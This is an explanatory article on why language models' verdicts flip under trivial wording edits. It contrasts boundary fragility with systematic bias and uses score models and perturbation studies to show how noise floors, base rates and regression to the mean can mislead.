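# Decision-boundary fragility and systematic bias as explanations of unstable language model outputs

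## Unstable verdicts and the two explanations

Language models judge essays, other models' answers, posts that may break a forum's rules, and quarrels between friends. A change of wording that ought to make no difference sometimes reverses their verdict, and researchers have two main explanations. The first, decision-boundary fragility, is that the case was so close that almost any change could have reversed the verdict. The second, systematic bias, is that the change pushes verdicts in a particular direction.

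Suppose Anna borrows Ben's bicycle, locks it outside a shop, and comes out to find it gone. Ben wants her to pay for it. A model reads a short account of the dispute, has to choose between "Anna should pay" and "Anna need not pay", and chooses the first. When someone adds the sentence "The bicycle was green" to the account and asks again, the model chooses the second. The bicycle's colour has no bearing on whether Anna should pay, so something other than the merits of the dispute seems to have decided at least one of the verdicts.

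*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) found similar instability. It gave four models 2,939 disputes from a Reddit forum where strangers decide who behaved badly. Adding one morally irrelevant sentence, removing a sentence, or altering a trivial detail such as the weather changed 7.5% of the verdicts.

### How a model arrives at a verdict

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*). The software then either takes the most probable token or makes a random draw weighted by the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls the draw, and at temperature zero the software always takes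 the most probable token. If the model gives "Anna should pay" a probability of 0.55 and the alternative 0.45, it answers "Anna should pay" every time at temperature zero, but an ordinary draw produces the alternative in about 45 runs out of 100.

One reason identical inputs get different answers is random sampling. Setting the temperature to zero removes the sampling but only hides the uncertainty behind it, as Messing (2026) points out in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*.

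Answers can vary even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces this to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition affects its result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself before adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is and affects the order of the additions. Other people's traffic can therefore slightly change the logits for Anna's dispute. Chauvin and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks and found that the probabilities of the reply fluctuated around their averages.

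The nudges are small, and whether they matter depends on the case. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran the same questions 50 times each through four mid-sized models on four kinds of chip. The logits varied by about the same amount everywhere, but the probabilities moved noticeably only when they lay between roughly 0.1 and 0.9, and hardly at all near 0 or 1. This is because of softmax, which, with two possible answers, makes the probability of one depend only on the difference between the two logits. Increasing that difference from 0 to 0.1 raises the probability from 0.500 to 0.525, while increasing it from 8 to 8.1 leaves the probability almost unchanged, above 0.999.

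### The terms

That difference between logits is the simplest version of an item's *score*, θ, where an item is one case or question. The score represents the model's underlying lean, positive toward one answer and negative toward the other. The *verdict* is the answer the model gives when it must choose among fixed options. The *decision boundary* is the score at which the verdict changes, here zero, and an item's *margin* is the distance between its score and that boundary.

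The score is partly an idealisation. Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning may settle the verdict before the model states it. The final token then looks near-certain even if another run would have reached the opposite answer. For such a model, the score has to represent its overall tendency towards one verdict across all the reasoning it might have produced. Outsiders often cannot read the probabilities anyway. Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, return them on request. Researchers usually estimate the margin from the gap between the two most probable answers when the probabilities are available, and can otherwise rerun the item to see how often the verdict repeats.

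A *perturbation* is a controlled change to the input or to the way the question is asked. A *flip* is a verdict on the perturbed input that differs from the verdict on the original. Since the verdict on the original may vary between runs, researchers have to choose which one to compare against. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used the most common verdict from three runs.

A flip rate means little without the *noise floor*, the rate at which verdicts change when the identical input is run again. Noise floors differ a lot between set-ups. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026), an audit of demographic bias in language models, reran its questions with a different random shuffle and found that 0.52% of 1.19 million matched decisions changed. On some small models in the same audit, swapping the order of the answer options flipped between 38% and 73% of verdicts, so rerun noise cannot explain those flips.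 Rerun noise is harder to rule out for van Nuenen and Sachdeva's disputes. Depending on the model, between 4% and 13% of the disputes did not get the same verdict in all three unedited runs, and the 7.5% flip rate for harmless edits falls inside that range. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.4, so the random draw contributes to the floor. The 4% to 13% range also overstates the floor relative to the flip rate, because each dispute had three chances to produce a stray verdict and each edited version had only one chance to flip.

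Some studies do not measure a noise floor. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) put typos, stray spaces and paraphrases into standard test questions and found that these edits could account for up to half of the variance in whether a model answered correctly. Because they ran each version only once, their figure includes rerun noise as well as the effect of the edits, so they treat it as an upper bound. Larger models are also affected. Claude Opus 4.5, a leading commercial model of late 2025, lost about 2% on one well-known benchmark from typos alone.

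### Two explanations of a flip

*Boundary fragility* is instability that has no preferred direction and arises because an item has a small margin. On this view, the remark about the green bicycle changed the verdict only because Anna's dispute was already close to the boundary. Any edit shifts the score a little, so a red bicycle or a doubled space might have had the same effect. In other disputes, the same sentence would tip the verdict against the borrower about as often as in her favour. The explanation is appealing because many disputes really are close, and a model that scores them near the boundary is arguably judging them correctly.

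*Systematic bias* is a shift of the score in a consistent direction, caused by something that should not matter. For example, a model might be more lenient toward borrowers whenever an account describes the borrowed object at length. The sentence about the colour would then shift the score toward the borrower in every such dispute, including the many where the margin is too large for the shift to change the verdict. This explanation is also plausible. Models learn from human text, in which irrelevant features often occur alongside relevant ones, and it would be surprising if none of those associations affected their verdicts.

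A single flipped verdict is not enough to determine which explanation is right. In one dispute studied by van Nuenen and Sachdeva, a man had questioned his girlfriend's wish for a cup of caffeinated tea because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models said that nobody was at fault. When the experimenters replaced his closing question about whether he was in the wrong with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models switched to blaming him. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe the dispute as occupying a "decision boundary", and the mildness of the original verdicts supports them. But the flips they report went against the man, as one would expect if protestations of innocence push models toward blame. Quite possibly both explanations are correct, since a modest push toward blame changes a verdict only when the model is already close to the boundary.

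"Bias" here has its statistical meaning. The 2021 book *Noise*, by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, explains it with two teams of shooters. One team's shots cluster below and to the left of the bullseye, which is bias, while the other team's scatter all around it, which is noise. A perturbation experiment compares verdicts before and after an edit, so a researcher can detect a directional shift even in a moral dispute where nobody can say which verdict is correct.

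Social prejudice differs from statistical bias, though the two overlap. A model that favours whichever option is listed first has a statistical bias but no prejudice, while one that judges the same conduct more harshly when the name suggests a particular ethnic group has both. A single answer that looks prejudiced does not establish either. On a question in *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* about which parents are attentive, a small Qwen model picked the low-income parents in one run and the affluent parents in two others, with no change to the question. Anyone who saw only one of those runs could have inferred a prejudice against affluent or low-income parents, depending on the run.

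If fragility alone explains the instability, a user can rely on verdicts with wide margins and send the close ones to a human. If a bias is at work, every case that contains the feature triggering it is suspect, even one with a wide margin, because the bias may have helped to widen it. Asking several times and averaging the verdicts removes independent noise but, as *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) sets out, leaves in place whatever the judgments share, so it helps with fragility but not with bias. A bias is also easier to exploit. A borrower who learns that mentioning the colour helps borrowers can mention it every time, whereas fragility gives her only another chance at a different verdict, and only if her case was close.

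### Two possibilities outside the pair

The edit may have changed the evidence, in which case the new verdict may be reasonable. If the added sentence had said that the lock was an old one Ben had supplied, a switch in Anna's favour would not be a failure. It is not always so easy to tell whether an edit has changed the evidence. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, Moradi and Samwald (2021) tested an earlier generation of models using automatic edits. Some edits swapped in synonyms, which turned "precious stone" into "valued rock", and others inserted negations, which turned a question about the planet known as red into one about a planet *not* known as red. They warned that someone has to check such word-level edits and either correct the expected answer or discard the item.

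Romanou and colleagues count an edit as preserving meaning if it leaves the expected answer unchanged and removes nothing that a reader needs to reach it. Of the edited questions they had checked, 99.8% kept all the crucial information. That test works for questions with an answer key, but a quarrel over a bicycle has none, so people must decide whether the edited story still describes the same quarrel. Two reviewers did this for 100 of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's edited disputes and agreed that the core conflict survived in every one. Even so, some of the edits added a line such as "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way", which a sensible human judge might well give some weight. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that a changed verdict in such cases could reflect either reasonable updating or susceptibility to rhetoric, and that their design does not separate the two.

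The other possibility is that the edit has a repeatable effect on each item, but the direction differs between items. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's account of noise among human judges helps explain this. If two judges sentence the same ten defendants, one may be tougher on average, which produces *level noise*. Each judge also varies from day to day with mood and tiredness, which is *occasion noise*. Finally, each judge reacts in her own way to particular kinds of case, so a generally lenient judge may be harsh on repeat offenders. Kahneman and his colleagues call this *pattern noise* and think it is often the largest of the three.

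Suppose two wordings replace the two judges, so that the account with the green bicycle and the account without it are each used to decide the same set of disputes. A difference in their average verdict corresponds to level noise. Variation between runs of the same wording corresponds to occasion noise, which the noise floor measures. Sibony and Sunstein write that "algorithms are noise-free", which is fair for a scoring formula but not true of language models as people actually run them. Pattern noise would mean that the sentence about the colour reliably helps the borrower in Anna's dispute and reliably hurts the borrower in the next one. What Kahneman and his co-authors call level noise is a systematic bias when two wordings are compared. Arbuzov instead counts everything that stays with a judge as bias, and only variation that is new on each occasion as noise.

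There is no sharp line between pattern effects and boundary fragility. An edit shifts an item's score by the sum of an amount common to all items, an amount specific to that item, and some random variation from the run. Under the fragility explanation, the common part is about zero and the other two are small, so only items near the boundary flip. Small item-specific effects are therefore part of that explanation. They become a separate explanation when they are large enough to move items with wide margins across the boundary. Even then, the flips could balance out over a whole set of disputes, and someone who looked only at the net change would wrongly conclude that the edit was harmless.

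Messing's statistical model includes a term for this, the interaction between item and prompt wording, and another for the interaction between item and judge. He applied the model to safety ratings that three language models gave to 141 responses. Differences in the judges' average severity accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and their disagreement on particular items accounted for another 16.7%. The item-by-wording term accounted for less than 5%, but this figure may understate how much pattern effects of wording matter. He varied only the wording of the instructions, not the material being judged. His percentages also describe the uncertainty of the *average* rating, where effects that point in different directions on different items mostly cancel, so an effect that is small by this measure can still decide what happens to Anna.

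## What each explanation predicts

A simple score model covers both explanations and can be used to work out which verdicts each would reverse and how many. A positive score θ favours the borrower, and a negative one favours the lender. An edit, such as the sentence about the green bicycle, changes the score to θ + m + ε. The push, m, is the same in every dispute. The disturbance, ε, varies randomly between disputes with an average of zero, and its standard deviation, τ, measures its typical size. m is zero if fragility is the whole explanation, and τ is zero if bias is.

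### Close cases flip under both explanations

Under fragility alone, a dispute flips when the disturbance ε moves it toward the boundary by more than its margin |θ|. If ε follows a bell curve, the probability of a flip is Φ(−|θ|/τ), where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations. This probability is 50% for a dispute exactly on the boundary, 16% at a distance of one τ, 2% at two, and 0.1% at three.

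Under bias alone, a push of 0.4 toward the borrower flips every dispute with a score between −0.4 and 0, and no others. A dispute at −0.3 flips, but one at −0.5 does not. A dispute the borrower was already winning cannot flip.

Both explanations therefore predict flips near the boundary, so finding them there does not show which explanation is right. In *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave yes/no questions about pictures to models that read both images and text, and inserted a random passage from Wikipedia. The flip rate was highest for questions with small margins and fell as the margin grew, as fragility predicts. But the flips also had a direction. When the inserted text came with a remark that it was possibly related to the image, Qwen2-VL-7B changed 42.0% of its answers on one benchmark, and its share of "yes" answers fell by 41.7 percentage points. That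 fall equals the flips to "no" minus the flips to "yes", so nearly all of the flips were to "no".

The total number of flips doesn't distinguish the two explanations either. Let f(0) be the density of scores at the boundary, the fraction of disputes per unit of score. A push of size m flips the verdicts in a strip of width m on one side of the boundary, which contains about f(0) × m of the disputes. A random disturbance moves scores up half the time, flipping verdicts just below the boundary, and down half the time, flipping verdicts just above it. The total fraction flipped is about f(0) times the average size of the disturbance, which is about 0.8τ for a bell curve. For 1,000 disputes whose scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, a disturbance with τ = 0.5 flips about 78 verdicts, 39 in each direction, and a push of 0.4 flips about 79, all in the borrower's favour.

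Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, tested this kind of count on models that had been shrunk to save memory, for example by storing their numbers with fewer digits. At each position in a text, Felicio checked whether the shrunken model chose the same next token as the original. The predicted flip rate was half the density of margins at zero multiplied by the average shift in the margin. The density is halved because margins have no sign, so it counts both sides of the boundary. Measured flip rates were between 0.93 and 1.09 times the prediction, depending on the kind of text. Among close decisions, a median of 50.4% of the shifts were toward the boundary, almost exactly the 50% expected by chance.

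This is close to a pure case of fragility, but it does not rule out systematic bias. Felicio classifies shifts as toward or away from the boundary, regardless of which token is leading. Compression that consistently favoured "yes" over "no" would strengthen the leading token when it was "yes" and weaken it when it was "no", and could still produce a figure near 50%.

Most edits probably involve both a push and a disturbance. If two disputes lie at a distance of τ from the boundary, one on each side, each flips 16% of the time when there is no push. With a push of half a τ toward the borrower, the dispute she was losing flips 31% of the time and the one she was winning flips 7% of the time. The average rises only from 16% to 19%, so a push of this size is much easier to detect from the direction of the flips than from the gross flip rate.

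### Verdicts as probabilities

The fixed rule ignores the fact that models often give different verdicts on the same input. A more realistic version gives each verdict a probability:

p = σ((θ + m)/s)

Here p is the probability of a verdict for the borrower, and σ is the logistic function, the two-answer form of softmax. It maps zero to 50%, large positive numbers to nearly 100% and large negative numbers to nearly 0%. The transition width, s, determines how gradually p changes as the score crosses the boundary.

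*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) applies this formula to moral dilemmas. Each dilemma has two forms, arranged so that any bias toward a word or a position on the page favors a course of action in one form and disfavors it in the other. The two probabilities are then σ((θ + m)/s) and σ((θ − m)/s). Huang estimated θ separately, from the models' numerical ratings of each course of action, so that θ was not derived from the same yes/no answers it was meant to explain.

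A fixed rule subject to a random disturbance produces almost the same S-shaped curve, Φ(θ/τ), which stays within one percentage point of a logistic curve with s = τ/1.7. Other processes produce this shape too, so a good fit does not establish that noise produced the curve or that s simply measures noise. Zhang (2025), in *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves*, lists noisy internal signals and the gradual accumulation of evidence as the usual explanations for such curves in human perception. Zhang then derives an S-shape from a decision maker for whom information is costly and who acquires only as much as is worthwhile.

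The width s describes how closely a model's verdict follows its own leaning, whereas temperature rescales the final probabilities of the answers. Huang ran every model at temperature one and still found widths that differed about thirtyfold.

### Saturation

The effect of a push is easiest to follow in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which for two answers is the difference between their logits. A push adds m/s to the log-odds of every item, but the probability moves most near 50%, as with rounding errors. Adding 0.8 to the log-odds raises an item at 50% to 69%, but raises one at 95% to only 97.7%.

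With 100 runs of each item, a change from 50 runs with a given verdict to 69 is easy to see, but a change from 95 to about 98 could be chance. An item is *saturated* when its verdict is so decided that a push has no visible effect on it, even though the push still moves the item's score.

Saturation can affect nearly a whole study. In *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, Kang (2026) asked a small Qwen model pairs of yes/no questions in both orders to test whether its answers followed a pattern psychologists had found in human surveys. Kang measured the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly. For 17 of the 18 pairs, nearly all of the probability was on one answer. Asking the model to play a survey respondent hardly helped, as 7 of 8 pairs were saturated. The results passed every quality check Kang had set in advance, so without a specific check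 for saturation they would have looked like usable survey data.

Because of saturation, the average effect of an edit depends on which items a researcher chooses. A push of 0.8 in log-odds adds 19 verdicts for the borrower in a set of 100 disputes that all start at 50%, but fewer than three if they all start at 95%. Huang distinguishes three possible reasons for a near-zero average. The model may be robust, though this explanation is convincing only if many items lie near its decision boundary. The items may start so close to 0% or 100% that even a sizeable push has little visible effect. Or the transition between verdicts may be so abrupt that hardly any items fall inside it, in which case researchers cannot tell from the data how large the push is. If a provider returns probabilities, researchers can avoid part of the problem by measuring the change in log-odds, because a push changes the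 log-odds by the same amount wherever an item starts.

Accuracy also limits how often a model's answers can change. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) covers how reordering the options in multiple-choice questions affects a model's answers. If the answer to a question changes between orderings, at least one of those answers must be wrong. With two options and two orderings, a model that is 95% accurate can therefore change its answer on at most 10% of the questions. A more accurate model may look more stable than a less accurate one even if reordering the options shifts its scores just as much.

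### Sliding the curve and flattening it

Imagine a graph with the score along the bottom and the probability of a verdict for the borrower up the side. A push slides the whole S-curve sideways. Additional noise makes it flatter, which in the formula means a larger s. (Psychologists call the position of the curve the criterion and its steepness the sensitivity.) The two changes have different effects on items that begin on opposite sides of the boundary:

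| Change | An item at 5% | An item at 50% | An item at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push of 0.8 in log-odds | 10.5% | 69% | 97.7% |
| Noise that doubles s | 19% | 50% | 81% |

Noise moves items on both sides of 50% toward 50%, while systematic bias moves them all in the same direction. The most informative items are those that already leaned in the direction of the suspected bias. For example, a borrower who was winning 80% of runs should win more of them if the sentence about the colour favours borrowers, but fewer if it only adds noise.

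One complication is that an edit can shrink every score without adding any noise. Wang and colleagues found that irrelevant text changed the gap in log-probability between "yes" and "no" to roughly a times its old value plus b. Across two models and four benchmarks, a lay between 0.48 and 0.62 and b between −0.92 and −1.61. The negative b is a push toward "no". Because a is below one, the text also roughly halved the strength of the original lean.

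For the model LLaVA-1.5-7B on the POPE benchmark, a was 0.55 and b was −1.05. A question that began at +1 ended at −0.5 and flipped to "no". A question that began at −1 ended at −1.6, further into "no", as expected from a push toward "no". But a question that began at −4 ended at −3.25, closer to the boundary despite the push. Someone who looked only at strongly held answers would have seen both "yes" and "no" weaken and could easily have blamed noise.

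Wang and colleagues suggest that the shrinking happens because the model divides a fixed total of attention across everything in its input, so additional text leaves less for the picture.

Unlike noise, shrinking is predictable. The straight line accounted for 74% to 90% of the variance in the new gaps. Wang and colleagues fitted the line on some questions and used it to undo the shift on others. This reduced the share of answers that differed from the originals from 16.6% to 6.1% on POPE and from 36.3% to 14.8% on another benchmark, GQA. A formula fitted to one set of questions can't undo fresh random disturbances in another, so most of those flips came from something systematic. The remaining flips could be due to noise, item-specific effects or imperfections in the line.

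### The base-rate trap

Counting the flips in each direction shows whether an edit favours one side, but comparing flip rates can mislead when one side starts with more verdicts. Suppose a model decides 1,000 disputes, 900 for the lender and 100 for the borrower, and a harmless edit then flips 20 verdicts each way. The totals are still 900 and 100, so the edit has not favoured either side. But 2.2% of the lender's verdicts flipped, compared with 20% of the borrower's. Anyone who compares these rates might conclude that the edit biases the model against borrowers, or that the model has difficulty maintaining a verdict in their favour.

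The rates differ because their denominators include disputes that were never likely to flip. If scores are spread smoothly, about as many disputes fall just below the boundary as just above it, and the flips come from these. The lender's 900 verdicts also include hundreds of lopsided disputes far from the boundary, which lower the rate.

One of Kang's propositions leads to the same result without using scores. In it, a respondent who is asked a second question sometimes repeats the previous answer and otherwise answers afresh according to the usual frequencies. Suppose a model repeats its verdict 78% of the time and otherwise draws a new one, which favours the lender nine times in ten. It will reverse 2.2% of its verdicts for the lender and 20% of its verdicts for the borrower, even though nothing in this process pushes verdicts either way.

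Equal flip rates can also make the treatment of the two sides look even-handed when it isn't. If 5% of each kind of verdict flipped instead, 45 verdicts would flip to the borrower and 5 to the lender, a net gain of 40 for borrowers. To detect a push, then, one should compare the numbers of flips, not the rates. The rates are still useful for measuring the risk to a particular party. A borrower who has just won faces a one in five chance of losing on the edited version, whatever the reason.

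### When pure noise favours one side

Comparing counts can also mislead, because noise alone can make them unequal. Astronomers call this Eddington bias, after Arthur Eddington's 1913 paper. *Interplanetary Scintillation studies with the Murchison Wide-field Array III* (2018) describes it for radio sources. Because faint sources outnumber bright ones, measurement errors push more sources above a survey's detection threshold than below it, so the survey counts too many sources just above the threshold.

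The same thing can happen at a decision boundary. Two disputes at equal distances on opposite sides are equally likely to cross, so the net flow depends on how many disputes there are on each side. If the density of scores rises steadily across the boundary, with slope f′(0), the density at distance d is 2f′(0)d higher on the denser side than on the sparser side. Multiplying this difference by the probability of crossing and integrating over all distances gives a net flow of f′(0)τ²/2 per item toward the sparser side.

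Suppose 1,000 disputes have a density of 200 per unit of score at the boundary, falling to 150 half a unit below it and rising to 250 half a unit above. A disturbance with τ = 0.5 flips about 80 of them, 46 from the denser side and 34 from the sparser side. A researcher would probably attribute that difference to chance. With 10,000 disputes, the counts would be about 461 and 336, a split that a fair coin would almost never produce. The researcher would then report a highly significant directional effect even though there was no push.

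The imbalance shrinks quickly as the noise gets smaller. Halving τ halves the number of flips but cuts the net flow to a quarter, from about 12 per 1,000 disputes to 3, whereas halving a push only halves its net flow. For a mild edit and smoothly spread scores, noise should therefore produce nearly equal numbers of flips in each direction. The astronomers' correction also depends on the square of the error and can be tiny. *The 2dF-SDSS LRG and QSO Survey*, a count of quasars, put it at 2% at most and left it out.

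A pile-up of cases on one side of the boundary is more serious. If a model weakly favors the borrower in 100 disputes, all 0.5τ above the boundary, and there are none just below it, noise flips about 31 to the lender and none to the borrower. Such pile-ups are plausible wherever a model has a mild default, such as saying that nobody was at fault when the story is unclear.

All of this assumes that the edited verdicts are noisier than the originals. If both come from single runs with equal noise and there is no push, the expected numbers of flips in the two directions are equal however the scores are distributed, because swapping the labels "original" and "edited" would reverse every flip without changing anything else. In the study by van Nuenen and Sachdeva the noise is unequal, since the most common of three original verdicts is steadier than the verdict from a single edited run. If a matched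 control, meaning an edit with no plausible direction that is treated the same way and is about as disruptive, produces the same imbalance, the imbalance is not evidence of a push.

### Regression to the mean

Unequal counts also arise when researchers choose their items from a single run. Suppose that a model reliably decides 400 disputes for the borrower and another 400 for the lender, and is equally likely to go either way on each of the remaining 200. In the first run it decides about 500 disputes for the borrower, 100 of them by chance. A researcher who wants to know whether borrowers can lose their advantage keeps these 500 and runs them again with an edit that has no effect. About 50 now go to the lender, which gives a flip rate of 10%, all in one direction, even though there is no push and the edit did nothing. The 500 discarded disputes would have supplied about 50 flips the other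 way.

Testing an edit only on questions that a model first answered correctly has the same flaw, because accuracy on those questions starts at 100% and can only fall.

The general phenomenon is regression to the mean. Francis Galton noticed in the nineteenth century that tall parents have children who are shorter than them on average. An extreme measurement is usually due partly to luck, which is unlikely to repeat. *Regressive research* (Shanks, 2016) shows how this misled psychologists studying unconscious learning. They picked out participants who scored at or below chance on a test of awareness, found that these people still did well on the task, and concluded that they had learned unconsciously. Shanks explains that measurement errors cancel out across a whole group, but not within a subgroup selected by its scores.

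The size of the effect depends on the correlation, r, between the two measurements. A case that is z standard deviations from the mean on one measurement will be, on average, r × z standard deviations from the mean on the other. Shanks simulated 200 participants with a correlation of 0.28 between awareness and performance. The quarter with the lowest awareness averaged 1.31 standard deviations below the mean in awareness but only 0.34 below in performance, close to the 0.36 that the formula gives.

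Margins also regress toward the average when they are measured again. If scores from two runs of the same items have a correlation of 0.7, an item two standard deviations above the average in one run will be, on average, only 1.4 standard deviations above it in the next. Sorting items by a single noisy estimate therefore puts some close items in the clear group and some clear items in the close group, which makes the difference in flip rates between the groups look smaller than it is. When the close items sorted as clear flip, a researcher could mistake the flips for clear verdicts reversed by a strong push.

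Regression to the mean draws extreme values inward but leaves the overall spread unchanged, so it cannot account for the reduced spread in Wang and colleagues' scores. If the scores were as spread out after the edit as before, the slope of the line would equal the correlation. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE, the correlation was 0.95 and the slope was 0.55, so the spread had fallen to about 58% of its original size.

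*Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* discusses the same error in medical programmes that enrol the most expensive patients and are then credited when costs fall. It recommends looking at a period without any programme or at a comparison group. The equivalent check for a language model takes little compute. Researchers can select items with one run, measure them with another, and rerun the selected items unedited alongside the edited ones.

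### How far a flip can reach

If an item with a wide, carefully measured margin flips, something must have moved it a long way. With one score and two answers, the score must move at least as far as its margin to reach zero. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, proved a version of this for image classifiers, which choose among many labels. If an edit flips the label, the original margin between the top two logits was at most √2 times the size of the disturbance, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared logit changes.

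If a disturbance changes the output, some other label's logit now at least equals that of the original top label. It started at least the margin below, so the fall in the original top logit and the rise in the other must add up to at least the margin. For a disturbance of a given length, this sum is greatest when the fall and the rise are equal and no other logit moves, and it is then √2 times the length. The disturbance must therefore be at least as long as the margin divided by √2. For example, if the top two logits are 5 and 3, the margin is 2, and lowering the first by 1 while raising the second by 1 produces a tie. That disturbance has length √2, and no shorter one could close the gap.

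The proposition holds whether the disturbance is random noise, a systematic push or any mixture of the two, so in general flips near the boundary do not favour either explanation. Kalita and Singh tried six mild image edits, including a two-degree rotation and a slight blur. In their convolutional networks, the size of the disturbance was almost unrelated to the image's margin, and most of the flips occurred on images with small margins.

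The relevant measure of an edit's size is how much it changes the logits, which may bear little relation to how large the edit looks. On one set of small photographs, compressing the image files changed the pixels about half as much as brightening the pictures did, but compression flipped 21.7% of the labels and brightening flipped 2.8%. A short edit to a text may likewise cause a large change in a language model's logits.

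Felicio proved a counterpart for language models in terms of probabilities. It measures disturbance by total variation, the amount of probability that moves from some tokens to others. If the most probable token changes, the total variation must be at least half the original gap in probability. For example, if the probabilities are 0.55 for "Anna should pay" and 0.45 for the alternative, at least 0.05 has to move for the answer to change. The rule held, as it must, at all 2.76 million flipped positions Felicio checked, but flip rates typically reached only 16% of the maximum it allows.

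One reason for the shortfall is that a large disturbance need not move the model toward the boundary. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) found that two rewrites of a prompt could both greatly change a model's internal state while only one changed its answer. In 37 cases where a rewrite had led to a wrong answer, the experimenters moved the internal state toward the one produced by the original prompt. This corrected 16 of the answers, while moving the state in random directions corrected none in 148 attempts.

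Kalita and Singh turned their proposition into a practical check. They measured how far the edits moved the logits of one set of images, then certified other images whose margins were too wide for nearly all such movements to flip them. At a tolerance of 5% they could certify 23% of the images, and in the worst of 84 runs only 0.3% of images were certified and flipped anyway. Researchers could do the same for verdicts by measuring how far neutral edits ordinarily move the scores. If a particular edit flipped a verdict by moving its score beyond that range, that would show the edit had done more than a neutral one. Similar shifts in other disputes would be needed to show that the edit pushes verdicts in the same direction generally and not just in one story.

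### Patterns and their rivals

An edit may still bias a model's answers even if it changes them no more often than the noise floor, which is the obvious first comparison. In *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, reordering the options changed a closed model's answers about as often as repeating the question in the same order. A large effect of order is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is possible, because a push of half a τ can leave the total number of flips almost unchanged while making flips in one direction more than four times as common as flips in the other. The table lists the main patterns an experiment might find.

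| Pattern | What it favours | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Flips fall mainly on items with small margins | Neither explanation, since both predict it | Any disturbance whose size is unrelated to the margin |
| Roughly equal numbers of flips each way | Fragility | Large item-specific effects that cancel out |
| Many more flips one way than the other | Bias | A pile-up of weakly held verdicts on one side, if the edited runs are noisier; items selected by their first verdict |
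| A higher flip rate for the rarer verdict | Neither explanation | Base rates alone |
| Probabilities on both sides move toward 50% | Fragility | An edit that shrinks all scores, as in Wang and colleagues; regression to the mean after selecting extreme items |
| Probabilities on both sides move the same way | Bias | An edit that changed the evidence |
| Items with wide margins flip | A strong bias or a large item-specific effect | Margins estimated from a single run; an edit that changed the evidence |
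| Hardly any verdicts change | Robustness | Saturation; too few items near the boundary |
| An edit flips no more verdicts than a rerun does | Rerun noise | A modest push that changes the direction of flips more than their number |

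## Uncertain items compared with clear ones

A common test for fragility is to sort items from uncertain to clear and see where the model's answers flip. Many flips among the uncertain items don't rule out systematic bias, because bias would also flip those items first, but they do give an idea of how far edits usually move the model's score. Flips among the clear items are harder to explain by small disturbances, provided those items were clear to the model itself.

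### Flips by margin in French questions

In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran this test with typing errors people make in French. They took multiple-choice questions from seven tasks, including reading comprehension, mathematics and moral choices, and dropped apostrophes, removed accents or replaced letters with their neighbours on the keyboard. Each question had a lightly edited version and a heavily edited one, but even the heavy edits changed only about 5% to 10% of the words. They tested six models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families.

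The researchers read the log-probability that a model gave to each answer code, instead of having it write out an answer, and converted these values into probabilities with softmax. This avoids random sampling, so answers should vary very little between reruns. They then took the questions a model had originally answered correctly, sorted them into four equal groups by the gap between the two most probable answers, and counted how many answers became wrong.

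The group with the smallest margins had between 73% and 97% of the flips with light edits, depending on the model, and between 63% and 94% with heavy edits. If the margin made no difference, it would have had 25%. For Qwen3-8B, heavy edits turned 115 correct answers wrong, and 99 of them were in that group. That is about 16% of the questions with the smallest margins and under 1% of all the others. Flips were least concentrated in Gemma-3-4B, the smallest model, where the rates were about 22% and 4%.

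Yu and colleagues also measured how far the edits moved the scores, using the correct answer's lead over its best rival in log-probability. For Qwen3-8B, heavy edits reduced this lead by 0.11 on average over all questions, but by 1.14 on the questions that went from right to wrong. Picking out the flipped questions naturally picks out large losses. But if the edits had simply taken 0.11 off every question, there would have been no large losses to pick out. Most of these flips therefore needed a shift peculiar to the question, which is what fragility predicts. (A push toward one answer letter could look similar, since it would help the correct answer on some questions and hurt it on others.)

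The quartiles contain only questions the model first got right, so they omit 83 of the 198 Qwen3-8B answers that heavy edits changed. Of those 83, 55 went from wrong to right and 28 from one wrong answer to another.

### Confident answers can be biased

*Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* found a similar concentration using confidence figures. Most of the models it audited are typed decision models, which choose from a list of options instead of writing text and can return probabilities with the choice. The audit asked each multiple-choice question twice, with the first two options swapped the second time. Eight of the models return confidence figures, and they had at least one flip in 82 combinations of model and dataset. In 79 of these, average confidence was lower on the items that flipped than on those that didn't, typically by 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. On one question, Jev, a commercial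 model, switched between "Can't be determined" and "the physician", with confidence of 0.43 and 0.34. On another, it chose "the physician" both times, with confidence of 0.94 and 0.92.

When the audit reran the questions without altering them, none of the 454,372 decisions with confidence of at least 0.7 changed. This result is less impressive because five of the seven models in this comparison changed no decisions at any level of confidence. The other two, Nimble-9B and Clef, changed 1.22% and 0.22% of their less confident decisions. The noisiest models in the audit don't report confidence, so the audit could not test the 0.7 threshold on them. The result also doesn't cover questions whose options were swapped.

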